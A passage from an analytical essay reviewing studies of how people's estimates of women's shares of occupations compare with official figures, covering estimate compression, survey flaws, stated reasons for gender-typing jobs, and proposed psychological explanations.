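√(17² + 30² − 2 × 0.755 × 17 × 30) ≈ 20 percentage points.

"Typical" here means the root mean square, a kind of average that gives large gaps extra weight. Some of those 20 points come from faulty official figures. If we use the correlation of 0.849 for the better-matched words and assume that their spread is about the same, the typical gap is still 18 points.

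The paper seems to have swapped the two standard deviations. It gives 17 points for the actual shares and 30 for the perceived ones. But 53 of the 290 actual shares are exactly 0% or 100%, so each of them is at least 44 points from the average of 44%. Those 53 alone would make the standard deviation about 19 points, even if every other share were exactly average, so 17 is impossible. The perceived shares run only from 15% to 84%, which fits a standard deviation of 17 much better than one of 30.

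The swap doesn't change the typical gap, because the formula gives the same result either way. But it does affect whether people seem to exaggerate the differences between jobs. In the figures as printed, perceptions vary more than reality, when in fact they vary much less.

### Estimates closer to the middle

Gygax and colleagues returned to the data a year later and fitted a straight line to the 205 better-matched words. With shares written as fractions, the line is

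perceived share = 0.242 + 0.479 × actual share.

The line relating respondents' estimates to the actual share of women starts at 0.242 and has a slope of 0.479, whereas completely accurate estimates would give a line that starts at 0 and has a slope of 1. When one job has 10 percentage points more women than another, respondents' estimates are only about 5 points higher on average. For a job with 5% women, the equation predicts an estimate of about 27% (0.242 + 0.479 × 0.05 = 0.266).

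Part of the flatness comes from the official figures, since missing numbers had left some occupations with recorded shares of exactly 0% or 100%. Gygax and colleagues therefore removed these words and fitted a second line to the remaining 154:

perceived share = 0.214 + 0.564 × actual share.

The table shows what the two equations give for a range of jobs.

| Actual share of women | Perceived share, 205 words | Perceived share, 154 words |
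|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 21% |
| 5% | 27% | 24% |
| 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 75% | 60% | 64% |
| 90% | 67% | 72% |
| 100% | 72% | 78% |

The second line is somewhat steeper, but both show strong compression. People overestimate the share of women in jobs that few women do and underestimate it in jobs that few men do. In the first equation, the error is zero when the actual share of women is about 46% and grows as the share gets further from that point.

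The direction of people's errors therefore depends on which jobs researchers ask about. People would probably overestimate the share of women in a survey about carpenters, pilots and engineers, and underestimate it in one about nurses, secretaries and nursery teachers.

Gygax and colleagues mistakenly wrote that people would judge an all-male job to be 89% male, but their equations give 76% and 79%. Reluctance to choose the end of the survey scale can explain a drop of at most 10 points, which would cover almost all of an 11-point drop. But the equations give a drop of 21 to 24 points, so more than half of it must come from something else. Their conclusion that the scale can't account for all of the compression is therefore much better supported than the 89% figure suggested.

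The equation describes the average over many jobs, and individual jobs lie above or below the line. The correlation and the spread of the estimates imply a typical distance from the line of about 9 points, half the typical distance from the actual share. For a job with 75% women, such as waiting tables in Britain, the first equation gives a perceived share of 60%, but respondents' answer for waiters was 45%. About half of the 30-point gap is the compression found across the whole list, and the other half is specific to the job or to the word "waiter".

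People who give compressed estimates can still have strong expectations. They may overestimate the number of women in an occupation and still fail to think of a woman when someone mentions it. Gygax and colleagues describe a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where a surgeon cries out, "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, but earlier research had found that many people could not work this out. Anyone who believes that even a small minority of surgeons are women knows enough to solve the riddle. People apparently treated "most surgeons are men" as if it meant that this surgeon had to be a man.

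### Seven very large gaps

The perceived and actual shares differed by more than 50 points for seven words: tailor, barber, probation officer, hunter, archivist, curator and butler. In every case, people thought the role was more male than it was in the official figures. Garnham and colleagues saw this as limited support for the idea that male stereotypes are stronger than female ones.

The support is very limited, because the official figures for at least six of the seven are unreliable. Four were recorded as 100% women, which in the British table could mean that the number of men was too small to print. The figures for two others came from categories that were too broad. That left only barbers, whose figure Garnham and colleagues accepted.

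Even this one is doubtful, because the British classification puts hairdressers and barbers in a single category, and hairdressers are far more numerous. If most British barbers are men, as most American ones are, the respondents who thought so were right, and the gap of more than 50 points comes from comparing their answer with a figure that mostly reflects hairdressers. In that case, none of the seven is good evidence that people are badly mistaken about who does a job.

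Some of these figures probably also affected the main results. When Gygax and colleagues removed the words with recorded shares of 0% or 100%, their set of sound figures shrank by 51, from 205 to 154. Only 53 of all 290 words had such shares, so at most two of them were among the doubtful ones. At least two of the four outliers with a share of 100% must therefore have been in the supposedly sound set, where they would have lowered the correlation and made the first line flatter.

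Waiting tables is a better example of a job that people wrongly think of as male, despite the problem with the word "waiter." The gap is smaller, but the official figure at least describes people who do that job.

### Other groups of respondents

Most of the British respondents were young women at one university, but the same compression appears in other groups. In a 1988 study, McCauley and colleagues asked five groups of Americans, among them high school students, college students and rail commuters, to estimate the percentages for occupations with strong sex stereotypes. All five groups made similar errors compared with the US census, consistently overestimating how equal the occupations were. McCauley and colleagues called these errors "antistereotypic". Freeland and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 for the most one-sided occupations.

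In the newest study, *Gender representation begets gender representation* (Lourenco, Novick and colleagues, 2026), 96 Americans estimated the share of women in occupations ranging from carpenter to philosophy professor. Each participant judged half of the 60 occupations using a slider from 0% to 100%, so they did not have to round to the nearest ten. Their average estimates correlated at 0.891 with the actual shares, slightly higher than the British figure.

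The correlation fell to 0.639 when Lourenco and colleagues used each person's single estimates instead of averages, while allowing for gender and education. One person may guess too high for librarians and another too low, and averaging about 48 answers cancels out much of this error. The higher correlation therefore reflects the group's combined knowledge, and a typical member knew a good deal less.

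An earlier version of the study shows how easily the correlation for single estimates can be confused with the correlation for averages. *Representation at Work* (Novick, 2022), an undergraduate thesis based on the same survey, gave 0.639 as the correlation across the 60 occupations. The later paper shows that this is the figure for single estimates. The thesis also reports a correlation of only 0.277 for six kinds of professor and calls it highly significant, which would be impossible with six data points but makes sense for a few hundred individual answers. With averages, the correlation for the professors is 0.932. A reader could therefore conclude from the thesis alone that the public knows very little about who teaches physics or history at universities, or from the paper alone that it knows almost everything.

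The same difference appears in research on gender stereotypes in general. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a review of 57 studies, published between 1975 and 2021, by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Judith Hall. The average correlation between beliefs and reality was 0.77 for groups and 0.54 for individuals. In 673 comparisons, people correctly judged which sex was higher on a measure about 85% of the time. They were less accurate about the size of the difference.

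Eagly and Hall also found that the direction of the error depends on what people are comparing. People underestimated the differences between women and men in occupations, cognitive abilities and academic performance, but overestimated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. Someone who underestimates how many nurses are women therefore does not necessarily underestimate how much women and men differ in personality.

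Averaging many answers removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people have in common. Collecting more estimates of the share of women among electricians would make the average more precise without bringing it much closer to the actual 3.5%.

In *Overestimating women's representation in medicine*, Begeny, Grossman and Ryan (2022) asked 425 British doctors to estimate the share of women in several parts of their own profession and compared the answers with official figures for 2017.

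| Group of doctors | Average estimate | Actual share of women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical consultants | 25% | 14% | +11 |
| Surgical trainees | 37% | 33% | +4 |
| Consultants in medical specialties | 43% | 37% | +6 |
| Trainees in medical specialties | 54% | 53% | +1 |
| General practitioners | 58% | 54% | +4 |
| Medical school graduates | 60% | 55% | +5 |
| General practice trainees | 64% | 69% | −5 |

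The largest error is at the top of the table, where women are rarest, and the only underestimate is at the bottom, where they are most common, which is the pattern compression would produce. A straight line through the seven pairs has a slope of about 0.76, compared with 0.48 for the British students. The two slopes are not strictly comparable, since the doctors used a slider and judged parts of a single profession, but the doctors plausibly knew more about medicine than the students knew about 205 different roles.

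Compression doesn't explain every error in the table. Women were already the majority of general practitioners and medical graduates, yet the estimates for both groups were too high, so these errors lead away from the middle. The doctors also seem to have had a slight general tendency to overestimate the share of women, which the students did not. Begeny and colleagues found virtually the same overestimates among doctors who worked in the area in question, so surgeons misjudged the share of women in surgery about as much as other doctors did.

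### Other countries

*Gender at Work Across Nations* is a useful check because its samples matched each country's population in age and gender. In 2018, people in Chile, China, Colombia, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Sweden and the United States estimated the percentage of men in 12 jobs. The researchers picked seven jobs that men dominate in the United States, such as soldier and judge, and five that women dominate there, such as nurse and secretary. They based the choice on American research, including a 1999 study by Cejka and Eagly in which perceived and actual shares also correlated strongly.

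Respondents in every country underestimated the gender imbalance in the jobs. Across the ten countries, they thought women made up 33% of workers in the male-dominated jobs and 62% in the female-dominated ones. This 29-point difference is modest for jobs selected because they were so imbalanced.

The American workforce is only a rough comparison for answers from ten countries, but it indicates the size of the errors. Respondents thought that 31% of chief executives and 38% of attorneys were women, fairly close to the American shares of 33.0% and 42.9% in 2025. They estimated 62% for nurses and 68% for nursery teachers, while women make up 87.3% of registered nurses and 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers in the United States. As in the British data, the estimates are least accurate for the occupations with the most one-sided workforces.

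The correlation between estimates and official statistics in the ten countries was 0.841. The researchers followed a convention that counts anything above 0.40 as high correspondence, which is a low threshold for a list of jobs that people could easily tell apart. The number of pairs behind the correlation is also unclear. The reported result implies 120, one for each job in each country, but official statistics were missing for some of them, particularly in China, Russia, Colombia and Indonesia.

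People's estimates also varied a good deal. Estimates of the share of women among nursery teachers had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so answers of 40% and of more than 90% were both common. The doctors' estimates for their own profession had standard deviations of only 10 to 12 points.

The researchers found no tendency for people in countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index, to see jobs as more divided between women and men. The index is broad, however, and does not measure how unevenly women and men are spread across occupations.

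Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a study that used a more direct measure of segregation and opinion polls from many nations. The study found that the belief that women are the more caring sex was stronger in countries where more women were concentrated in jobs such as teaching. This is a belief about women's character, so the finding doesn't show that people in those countries estimate the share of female teachers any better or worse.

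For Hungary there are ratings instead of estimates, and Farkas and Németh describe their association with the census shares as moderately strong.

### Changes since the 1970s

The share of women has risen in many occupations since Shinar had students rate occupations in 1975, so researchers have repeated the survey to see whether the ratings changed too. When Beggs and Doolittle had students rate the same occupations again, the jobs still formed a continuum from masculine to feminine. Beggs and Doolittle compared the ratings with the percentages of women in 1975 and 1988 and suggested that people may not base their ratings on the actual percentages. Women tended to see jobs as more neutral than men did.

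*Effects of demographic, experiential, and attitudinal factors on occupational sex stereotypes*, a similar study with 366 students, found a larger change. The students' ratings differed significantly from Shinar's, and women's ratings had shifted more than men's. Ratings also varied with how long students had worked under female managers and with their attitudes towards women in management.

The results can be reconciled, because the ratings of all the jobs could move some way towards the neutral point while keeping roughly the same order. That would change the scores but preserve the continuum. The order of occupations by their actual share of women also changes slowly. Carpentry, for example, was mostly male and nursing mostly female in both 1975 and 1988. We would therefore expect a stable order of ratings whether or not people pay attention to the percentages. Jobs in which the share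 of women changed a great deal are more informative on this point. Differences between the students could also matter, because the researchers surveyed new groups each time.

Ratings can't show whether the gap in percentage points has grown or shrunk. Neither can the British equation, because it compares different jobs at one time. Its slope of 0.479 doesn't mean that people's estimates would rise by about 5 points if the share of women in a job rose by 10 points over a decade. The estimates might not change until well after the workforce had, or they might rise faster if newspapers covered the change heavily.

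Outdated information can't be the main reason why people overestimate the share of women in the most male-dominated jobs, though it could explain some individual errors. Gygax and colleagues point out that people with outdated beliefs would report too many men in traditionally male occupations, because most of these used to have even fewer women. The British respondents tended to report too few men instead. For a job with 5% women, the line gives an estimate of 27%, a share that the job may never have had.

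## The reasons people give for calling a job masculine or feminine

When asked why they see a job as masculine or feminine, most people mention the work itself and few mention the ratio of women to men. In the Hungarian survey by Farkas and Németh, 47% of respondents said they had judged by the physical abilities a job requires, 30% by personality traits and only 20% by the proportion of men and women who do it. If people judge a job by the work rather than by who does it, it is less surprising that their ratings sometimes disagree with the census. But the percentages come from one question with a short list of answers, and other studies suggest that people's reasons depend on who does the job more than they realise.

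The preprint labels both of the larger figures "physical abilities", which must be a mistake. *Social biases in machine learning* (Farkas, 2020), a thesis based on the same survey, gives 30% for personality traits and 47% for physical abilities.

### How the Hungarian survey worked

The research company Inspira Group surveyed the 1,000 respondents. Of the 100 jobs on the list, 40 came from an earlier survey of occupational prestige and 60 were among the largest occupations in the 2011 census. Farkas looked for a mix of high-status and low-status jobs, and of jobs done mainly by men and mainly by women. She also preferred jobs that matched exactly one census category, which avoids much of the trouble that Garnham and colleagues had with British job titles.

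She left out titles that reveal the worker's sex, such as "titkárnő" (female secretary), unless Hungarian had a neutral alternative. This was sensible, but it removed some jobs that people probably see as very feminine.

Each person rated only 20 jobs, in random order, to keep them from getting tired. About 200 people therefore rated each job. The six-point scale has no midpoint, so someone who considered a job neutral had to lean slightly to one side by choosing 3 or 4.

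To calculate the masculinity scores, Farkas weighted each answer by its distance from the middle of the scale, which is 3.5, so that a 1 or a 6 counted five times as much as a 3 or a 4. The calculation for carpenters looks like this:

| Rating | Answers | Weight | Weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very masculine) | 170 | 2.5 | 425 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
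| 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 6 (very feminine) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The masculine side adds up to 446.5 and the whole column to 454, so the score is 446.5 ÷ 454, or 98% masculine. There are 196 answers instead of 200, perhaps because four people skipped the job. Even if all four had chosen 6, the score would still have been 96%.

The method works well for carpenters but can give odd results for other jobs. If all 200 people rated a job 3, or slightly masculine, the masculine side would add up to 100 and the feminine side to 0. The job would then score 100% masculine, higher than carpentry. A simple average would distinguish the two jobs, with 3 for this one and about 1.3 for carpenters.

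A few strong opinions can also outweigh many weak ones. Suppose 100 people rate a job 3, 80 rate it 4 and 20 rate it 6. Half lean masculine and half lean feminine, but the score is only 36% masculine because the 20 people who chose 6 count for as much as the 100 who chose 3.

### Ratings and the Hungarian census

Farkas plotted the scores against the share of women in each job in the 2011 census. People generally gave more feminine ratings to jobs with more women, but shoemakers, delivery workers and administrative managers were among the exceptions.

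The percentages in the thesis imply that respondents rated 66 of the 100 jobs as more masculine and 34 as more feminine. Farkas had tried to balance the list, so respondents may have tended to see jobs as masculine, or the list may still have contained more jobs done mainly by men. Google Translate's choice of pronoun matched the ratings for 80 jobs but the census majority for only 70, so the ratings and the census majority must have differed for at least ten jobs.

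Farkas drew a diagonal line on the graph where the score equals the share of women. Some jobs had more women than their ratings would suggest, and she interpreted this as a sign that attitudes had not caught up with changes in society. That may be true of some of these jobs, but a job's distance from the line doesn't measure the gap between its perceived and actual shares of women. If women were 60% of the workers in a job and everyone rated it 4, it would score 100% feminine and be 40 points from the line, even if every respondent knew the right percentage.

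The disagreement about which sex is in the majority is more informative, since it doesn't depend on treating the score as a share of workers. It still doesn't prove that anyone was wrong about the workforce. People may have been judging the work itself, which is why the question about reasons matters.

### What the answers about reasons can show

Respondents were told to mark only one reason for deciding that the job was masculine or feminine: the proportion of men and women, the personality traits connected with the job, the physical abilities it requires, or "other". With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain why so many more chose physical abilities than the proportion of men and women.

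The respondents seem to have given one answer for all 20 jobs, so it is harder to say which jobs they had in mind. The people who rated carpenters also rated loaders, electricians, farm workers, accountants, social workers and graphic designers. Someone could have thought about strength for the loaders, patience for the social workers and the people in their own office for the accountants. Having to choose one answer, they might have picked strength because it seemed the most obvious. Some respondents said they had used more than one criterion.

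The 47% therefore doesn't mean that physical abilities decided 47% of the ratings. The thesis also reports the reasons only for the survey as a whole, so we can't use them to explain the result for any particular job. For example, we don't know whether the people who rated shoemakers were thinking of strength, character or a shoemaker they had met.

The list of answers also left out intellectual abilities. In Cejka and Eagly's 1999 study, psychology students thought that qualities such as being analytical or good with numbers, which they associated with men, mattered most for success in male-dominated jobs. A Hungarian respondent who considered mathematicians masculine for this reason would have had to choose "other" or count these abilities as "personality traits". The first three answers account for 97% of respondents, so few chose "other", and some of the 30% who chose personality may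 have been thinking of intellectual abilities.

A more basic problem is that people may not know why they judged a job to be masculine or feminine. Someone who has only ever seen men working as carpenters may come to think of carpentry as masculine. When asked why in a survey, they might think of heavy beams and sincerely answer "physical abilities", but that reason might never have occurred to them if half the carpenters they had seen were women.

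Another person may really have started from the beams and concluded that carpentry was a man's job. Both people would rate carpenters 1 and give the same reason. Both would also give masculine ratings to jobs that mostly men do, so the association between ratings and census shares doesn't help to tell them apart.

Farkas could have learned more by comparing the ratings of people who gave different reasons. About 40 of the 200 people who rated each job would have said they went by the proportion of men and women. If their ratings had followed the census more closely than everyone else's, that would have been evidence that the stated reasons played a part in how people judged the jobs. If all the groups had given much the same ratings, the reasons would look more like explanations people came up with afterwards.

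### Reasons in people's own words

Finnish pupils gave similar reasons without a list to choose from. *Finnish Ninth Graders' Gender Appropriateness of Occupations* (Ikonen, Leinonen and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 246 pupils about to finish compulsory school. About half (51%) agreed that some occupations are more suitable for men than for women, and 43% agreed that some are more suitable for women. Boys agreed with both statements more often than girls did. The pupils could then explain their answers in a comment box.

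Roughly 80 pupils wrote something in support of the statement, and 60 of them (41 girls and 19 boys) mentioned physical qualities for men's jobs. Their examples included construction labourers, firefighters, miners and police officers. One girl wrote of "jobs that require muscles".

The reasons pupils gave for calling a job feminine were much less clear. According to the abstract, they mostly referred to women's interests, but by the paper's count only five did. Sixteen mentioned ways of thinking or working they considered typical of women, such as being precise or staying focused. The largest group, 38 of 61, gave no reason that fitted any of the researchers' categories. Many of them just named a job, such as cosmetologist.

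None of the pupils wrote that women's jobs call for a caring personality, even though many of their examples came from health care. They may have thought this too obvious to write down. The researchers also interviewed seven school guidance counsellors, who said pupils did link women's jobs with feminine personality traits. Cejka and Eagly's students, who rated a list of traits, considered qualities such as being nurturing and cooperative the most important for success in female-dominated jobs. People answering an open question give the reasons that come to mind first, which may be only part of what they believe.

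The students and the pupils also differed about men's jobs. The students rated physical qualities as only somewhat important for success in them, although their list included construction labourers and truck drivers. The difference is probably because the pupils chose their own examples and picked jobs in which strength is easy to notice. No pupil mentioned science, engineering or another technical field. If more of them had thought of engineers, strength would surely have come up less often. The Hungarian list also had many manual jobs, including bricklayers, forklift drivers and lathe operators, which may have helped make physical abilities the most common answer.

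Very few pupils referred to the ratio of women to men. Two girls noted that some jobs have mostly female workers, and five that some have mostly male workers. However, Ikonen and colleagues had asked the prescriptive question of which jobs were suitable for women or men, and "most of them are men" doesn't explain why a woman should not do the job. The Hungarian question was about what seems masculine or feminine, so the ratio was a good answer, and 20% gave it.

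### Comparing jobs without asking for reasons

Researchers can ask people what different jobs require and compare the answers, which avoids relying on people's knowledge of their own reasons. Kim and colleagues did this with their 36 occupations in New Zealand. The 132 participants each rated three jobs: one seen as mostly female, one as mostly male and one as balanced. They rated the importance of 67 attributes for each job from 1 ("not at all important") to 7 ("vitally important"), and did not have to say whether a job was masculine or why.

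Kim and colleagues used statistical analysis to sort most of the attributes into five sets. The table shows how much more important each set was for jobs seen as mostly male than for jobs seen as mostly female. A negative number means the set was more important for jobs seen as mostly female.

| Set of attributes | Examples | Difference in rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicality | hardy, violent | 1.56 | 0.20 to 2.92 |
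| Work identity | dedicated, hardworking | 0.52 | −0.96 to 2.00 |
| Precision | accuracy, hand-eye coordination | 0.43 | −0.65 to 1.53 |
| Interpersonal skills | friendly, communication skills | −0.90 | −1.78 to −0.02 |
| Creativity | acting skills, fashionable | −1.25 | −2.32 to −0.19 |

The difference for physicality is the largest, which fits the answers from Hungary and Finland. Another group of participants had named attributes without prompting and mentioned physical ones only for the male jobs. The intervals are wide, though, and the one for interpersonal skills nearly includes zero. We can be fairly confident about the direction of the three statistically significant differences, but much less confident about their size.

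Even for the male jobs, the average importance rating of physical attributes was only close to the middle of the scale. This is consistent with the Hungarian answers, because to explain why a job seems masculine, people need something that sets it apart from other jobs, which need not be what matters most for doing it well. They may consider accuracy more important than toughness for a job and still call it masculine because of the toughness, since accuracy matters in women's jobs too.

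Physical demands are much less useful for explaining why a job seems feminine. The balanced jobs had the lowest physicality scores, 1.99 points below the male jobs and 0.43 points below the female ones. If requiring less strength made a job seem more feminine, the balanced jobs should have scored between the other two groups. Their difference from the female jobs is small and may be due to chance, but even then it gives no sign of such an effect. Interpersonal skills are a more likely explanation, because participants considered them important for the female jobs and neither important nor unimportant for the other two groups.

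The Hungarian question asked about masculine and feminine jobs together, so the 47% may hide a similar difference. Respondents may have thought mostly of physical abilities for the masculine jobs and of personality for the feminine ones. If so, the mix of jobs would have favored physical abilities, since 66 of the 100 were on the masculine side.

Kim and colleagues' results don't show whether people see a job as male because they think it requires strength, or the reverse. The researchers chose the jobs by their perceived share of women, so people already held both beliefs.

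The example of precision suggests that people at least sometimes start from the job and then find a quality that fits it. One of the Finnish girls wrote that "tasks that require precision are usually suitable for women." In New Zealand, the participants who named attributes without prompting mentioned precision much more often for men's jobs. If people can use the same quality to explain why one job suits women and another suits men, that quality can't be what decides which jobs they see as masculine or feminine.

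### Jobs with about as many women as men

People also seem to judge by more than the ratio when a job's workforce is balanced. In a 1991 study, Glick measured the personality traits that people link with occupations and found that most jobs with balanced sex ratios were strongly gender-typed. People associated these jobs with distinctly masculine or distinctly feminine traits, though they should have seemed neither masculine nor feminine if only the ratio mattered.

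Glick's study is better evidence for the importance of traits than the Hungarian answers, because it doesn't depend on people explaining themselves. But since it measured traits directly, it shows only that people have ideas about the character a job requires, not that they use those ideas when someone asks how masculine the job is. A respondent could think a job calls for a masculine trait such as ambition and still rate it as neutral after remembering how many women do it.

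Balanced jobs may also have been less balanced in the past. If a profession was mostly male for a century, people could have learned to describe it in masculine terms and kept doing so after women joined. The traits would then still reflect the earlier workforce.

People might also call a job masculine because it is prestigious. Cejka and Eagly's students believed that people needed masculine traits of personality and intellect to succeed in prestigious occupations, and a masculine personality to succeed in highly paid ones. But Glick and two colleagues found in 1995 that people's images of occupations vary along two separate dimensions, prestige and gender type, so we can't infer how masculine a job seems from how prestigious it seems.

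The two findings can both be right, because a job can seem masculine for more than one reason. People may see surgery as masculine because it takes decisiveness, and bricklaying because it takes strength. Surgery has much more prestige than bricklaying. If there are enough jobs of both kinds, prestige and masculinity will be only weakly related overall, even though people consider certain masculine traits necessary for high-prestige jobs.

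### Where women's jobs require more strength

The evidence so far has been about what people believe jobs require. Hsiung (2022), in *Gender-Typed Skill Co-Occurrence and Occupational Sex Segregation*, compared actual requirements with the share of women in American occupations from 2011 to 2015. The requirements came from O*NET, a database in which occupational analysts and people who do the jobs rate what the work involves, and the shares of women and men came from the Current Population Survey.

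In the 339 nonprofessional occupations, the more strength an occupation required, the fewer women worked in it, as the Hungarian and Finnish respondents would have expected. But in the 85 professional occupations, which include scientists, lawyers, teachers and health workers, strength requirements rose with the share of women.

Hsiung first considered whether men had left the physically demanding professions to women because strength has little value in professional work. If so, professions that require more strength should have lower pay or prestige after controlling for other skills. She found no significant relationship between required strength and either pay or prestige.

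Hsiung's data fit another explanation better. She argues that men avoid caring work, or that employers, schools and parents steer them away from it, and that this also keeps them out of the professions that require the most strength, because those professions usually involve helping and caring for others too. Registered nurses and physical therapists, for example, need more strength than most professionals and also do far more helping. Her data had almost no professional occupations that required a lot of strength but little helping. In nonprofessional work, strength and helping did not go together in this way, so avoiding care work did not lead men away from physically demanding jobs.

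"More strength" here means more than other professionals need. A nurse, for example, may need more strength than a lawyer but less than a bricklayer. Professional occupations generally require much less strength than other work. Their median strength requirement was 0.78 standard deviations below the average of all occupations, while the median for nonprofessional jobs was 0.29 above it.

Judging jobs by strength therefore works fairly well across the whole workforce. Someone who knew only how physically demanding carpentry and accounting were would guess correctly which had more men. But the same person would wrongly guess that nursing had more men than computer programming, because nursing takes more strength. People see nursing as a women's job, so they must judge by more than strength, even if strength is the first reason many of them give.

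The Hungarian respondents may not know that nurses need strength. Hsiung writes that popular images of women's professions don't emphasise physical demands. A respondent could have judged every job by strength, as they said they did, and still have rated nurses as feminine because they pictured a nurse taking a temperature rather than lifting a patient. This doesn't explain why people notice the heavy work in some jobs and not in others. One possible explanation is that they notice it when they already think of the job as a man's.

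Hsiung found a similar pattern for precise work with the hands. Earlier research had classified this as a feminine skill, in line with what the Finnish girl wrote about precision. But in both professional and nonprofessional occupations, men were more common where the job required more of it. Hsiung attributes this to the fact that such work often involves machines and tools, which people see as masculine. Because jobs combine skills, a survey that asks for a single reason may miss what makes a job seem masculine or feminine.

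Nursing shows that people don't judge jobs by strength alone, but not whether they judge by the caring involved or by the number of women, since both make nursing seem feminine. To separate these two reasons, researchers would need physically demanding jobs that mostly women do and that involve little care for other people. Hardly any of Hsiung's professions fit that description. Cleaning hotel rooms may come closer, and one of the Finnish boys wrote that women are better at "cooking, cleaning and teaching", so he evidently didn't think that hard physical work made cleaning a job for men.

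## What may produce the gap

The reasons people give for their ratings don't explain why they overestimate the share of women among electricians and underestimate it among nurses. Psychologists and economists have suggested several other causes, each predicting a different pattern of errors. More than one may contribute. For example, a general habit of guessing too close to the middle could affect every job, while something else causes the large error about waiters.

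### Estimating any proportion

People make similar errors about groups that have nothing to do with work. In two polls, YouGov asked Americans what percentage of adults belong to each of 43 groups. The average estimate was 30% for gay men and lesbians and 21% for transgender people, compared with true figures of about 3% and 0.6%. But Americans underestimate the size of large groups, such as White people and Christians.

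Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argued that most of the error in people's estimates of the size of demographic groups comes from how people judge proportions in general. Journalists and researchers have often blamed fear of minorities or slanted media coverage instead. The study analysed estimates from 14 countries and found the same curve whatever the country or topic. People overestimated small groups, underestimated large ones, and were furthest off, relative to a group's true size, when the group was very small. People make the same kind of error when they judge how many dots on a screen are white or how many letters in a string are "a", which fear cannot explain.

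Their explanation has two parts. The first is that people combine what they know about a group with what they expect of groups in general. Cambodian Americans, for example, make up about 0.07% of the US population. Someone who has hardly ever met one might be inclined to guess close to zero. But most groups that people hear about are much larger, so that person can reasonably suspect that their own experience is unrepresentative and guess higher. Over many guesses this adjustment reduces the total error, though it makes the answers too high for very small groups and too low for very large ones.

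The other part is that people seem to think in odds instead of percentages. The odds compare a group with everyone outside it, so a share of 20% has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a share of 50%, negative for smaller shares and positive for larger ones. In its simplest form, the model is

log-odds of the estimate = *w* × log-odds of the actual share + (1 − *w*) × log-odds of the expected share.

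The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much people rely on their knowledge of the particular group. When *w* is 1, their estimate is correct, and when it is 0, they give the same answer for every group.

Landy and colleagues did not apply the model to women's shares of occupations, but it fits the British estimates quite well. If people expect a typical job to have 50% women and *w* is 0.4, the formula gives an estimate of 24% for a job with 5% women, while the two straight lines fitted to the British data give 24% to 27%. For a job with 75% women, the formula gives 61% and the lines give 60% to 64%. For a job with 90% women, the formula gives 71% and the lines give 67% to 72%.

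The weight of 0.4 is simply a value that fits these averages, and individual people may need a higher or lower one.

The British data can't show whether this curve is better than a straight line, because the two differ most for extremely one-sided jobs, and the official table often had no usable number for those. For a job with 0.5% women, the curve gives 11% and the first line gives 24%.

The model also predicts that people who are less certain will rely more on their general expectation. That would fit the finding that the British doctors' estimates for their own profession were less compressed than the students'.

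The estimate for waiters is harder to explain. Pulling an estimate of women's share from 75% towards 50% can bring it down to 61%, or even 51%, but not to the 45% that respondents gave. It could fall that far if people expected men to dominate most jobs, but then their estimates of women's share should have been too low across the whole list, and on average they were about right.

If the model is correct, part of the gap arises when people turn an impression into a number. Someone may have a good sense of how few electricians are women and still estimate their share at 24%. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, a summary of the research for the Psychonomic Society, Weisberg warns against treating ordinary estimation errors as evidence of prejudice. By the same reasoning, a high estimate of the share of women among electricians is not evidence of egalitarian views.

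### Noticing whoever is unusual

The error may also begin earlier, when people see who is around them. In *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022) proposed that members of a minority stand out because they are uncommon, so observers notice and remember them more. Across 12 experiments with 942 participants, people overestimated how many minority members they had seen. A visitor to a building site might similarly remember the one woman there and forget most of the men.

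Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, objected that people also overestimate how many marbles are blue when most are red. They accepted that rare things seem more common than they are, but disputed that people overestimate a group more because they know it is a minority in society.

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, again attributed such errors to the way people estimate under uncertainty. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) replied with two experimental results in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*. When 45% of the faces on display were Black, participants' average estimate was above 50%, which a pull towards an expected share of 50% or less could not have produced. When a group made up 25% of the faces,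 participants overestimated its share more if the group was Black than if it was White. Kardosh and Sklar think both mechanisms probably contribute.

Salience and compression both make the rarer sex seem more common, so they predict errors in the same direction for most occupations. Their predictions differ for jobs close to an even split. British doctors overestimated the female majority among general practitioners, which compression can't explain. Salience might explain it if the doctors still noticed female colleagues more because medicine used to be a male profession. Nobody has run the face experiments with people at work, so this is only a possibility.

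### An outdated picture of the workforce

People may form an impression of a job when they are young and revise it slowly. If so, their estimates should resemble the workforce of some years ago, with the largest errors in jobs where the share of women has changed fastest and little error where it has hardly changed.

American doctors show how this prediction differs from compression. Women made up 32% of them in 2005 and about 41% in 2025. Someone with a twenty-year-old picture of the profession would answer 32%, while someone with current knowledge who compresses as in the formula above would answer 46%. A person who did both would start from 32% and answer 43%, close to the actual share. An accurate estimate can therefore result from two errors that cancel out, and researchers would need to compare many jobs to separate them. They could check whether, among jobs with the same share of women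 today, people give lower estimates for those in which the share rose fastest.

No one seems to have tested whether beliefs lag behind changes in the actual ratios of women to men. Garnham and colleagues gave outdated ratios as one reason for comparing beliefs with official figures, but they had only one set of figures for each occupation, so they couldn't measure change. The studies that repeated Shinar's survey followed ratings over time, not percentages.

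The indirect evidence gives little support to the delay hypothesis. Women made up a much smaller share of British surgical consultants than of surgical trainees, so their share of consultants was probably rising. If doctors had been relying on an outdated picture, they would have underestimated the share of women among consultants, but their average estimate was 11 percentage points too high. They may have heard so much about women entering surgery that they overestimated how far the change had gone, which would be the opposite of a delay.

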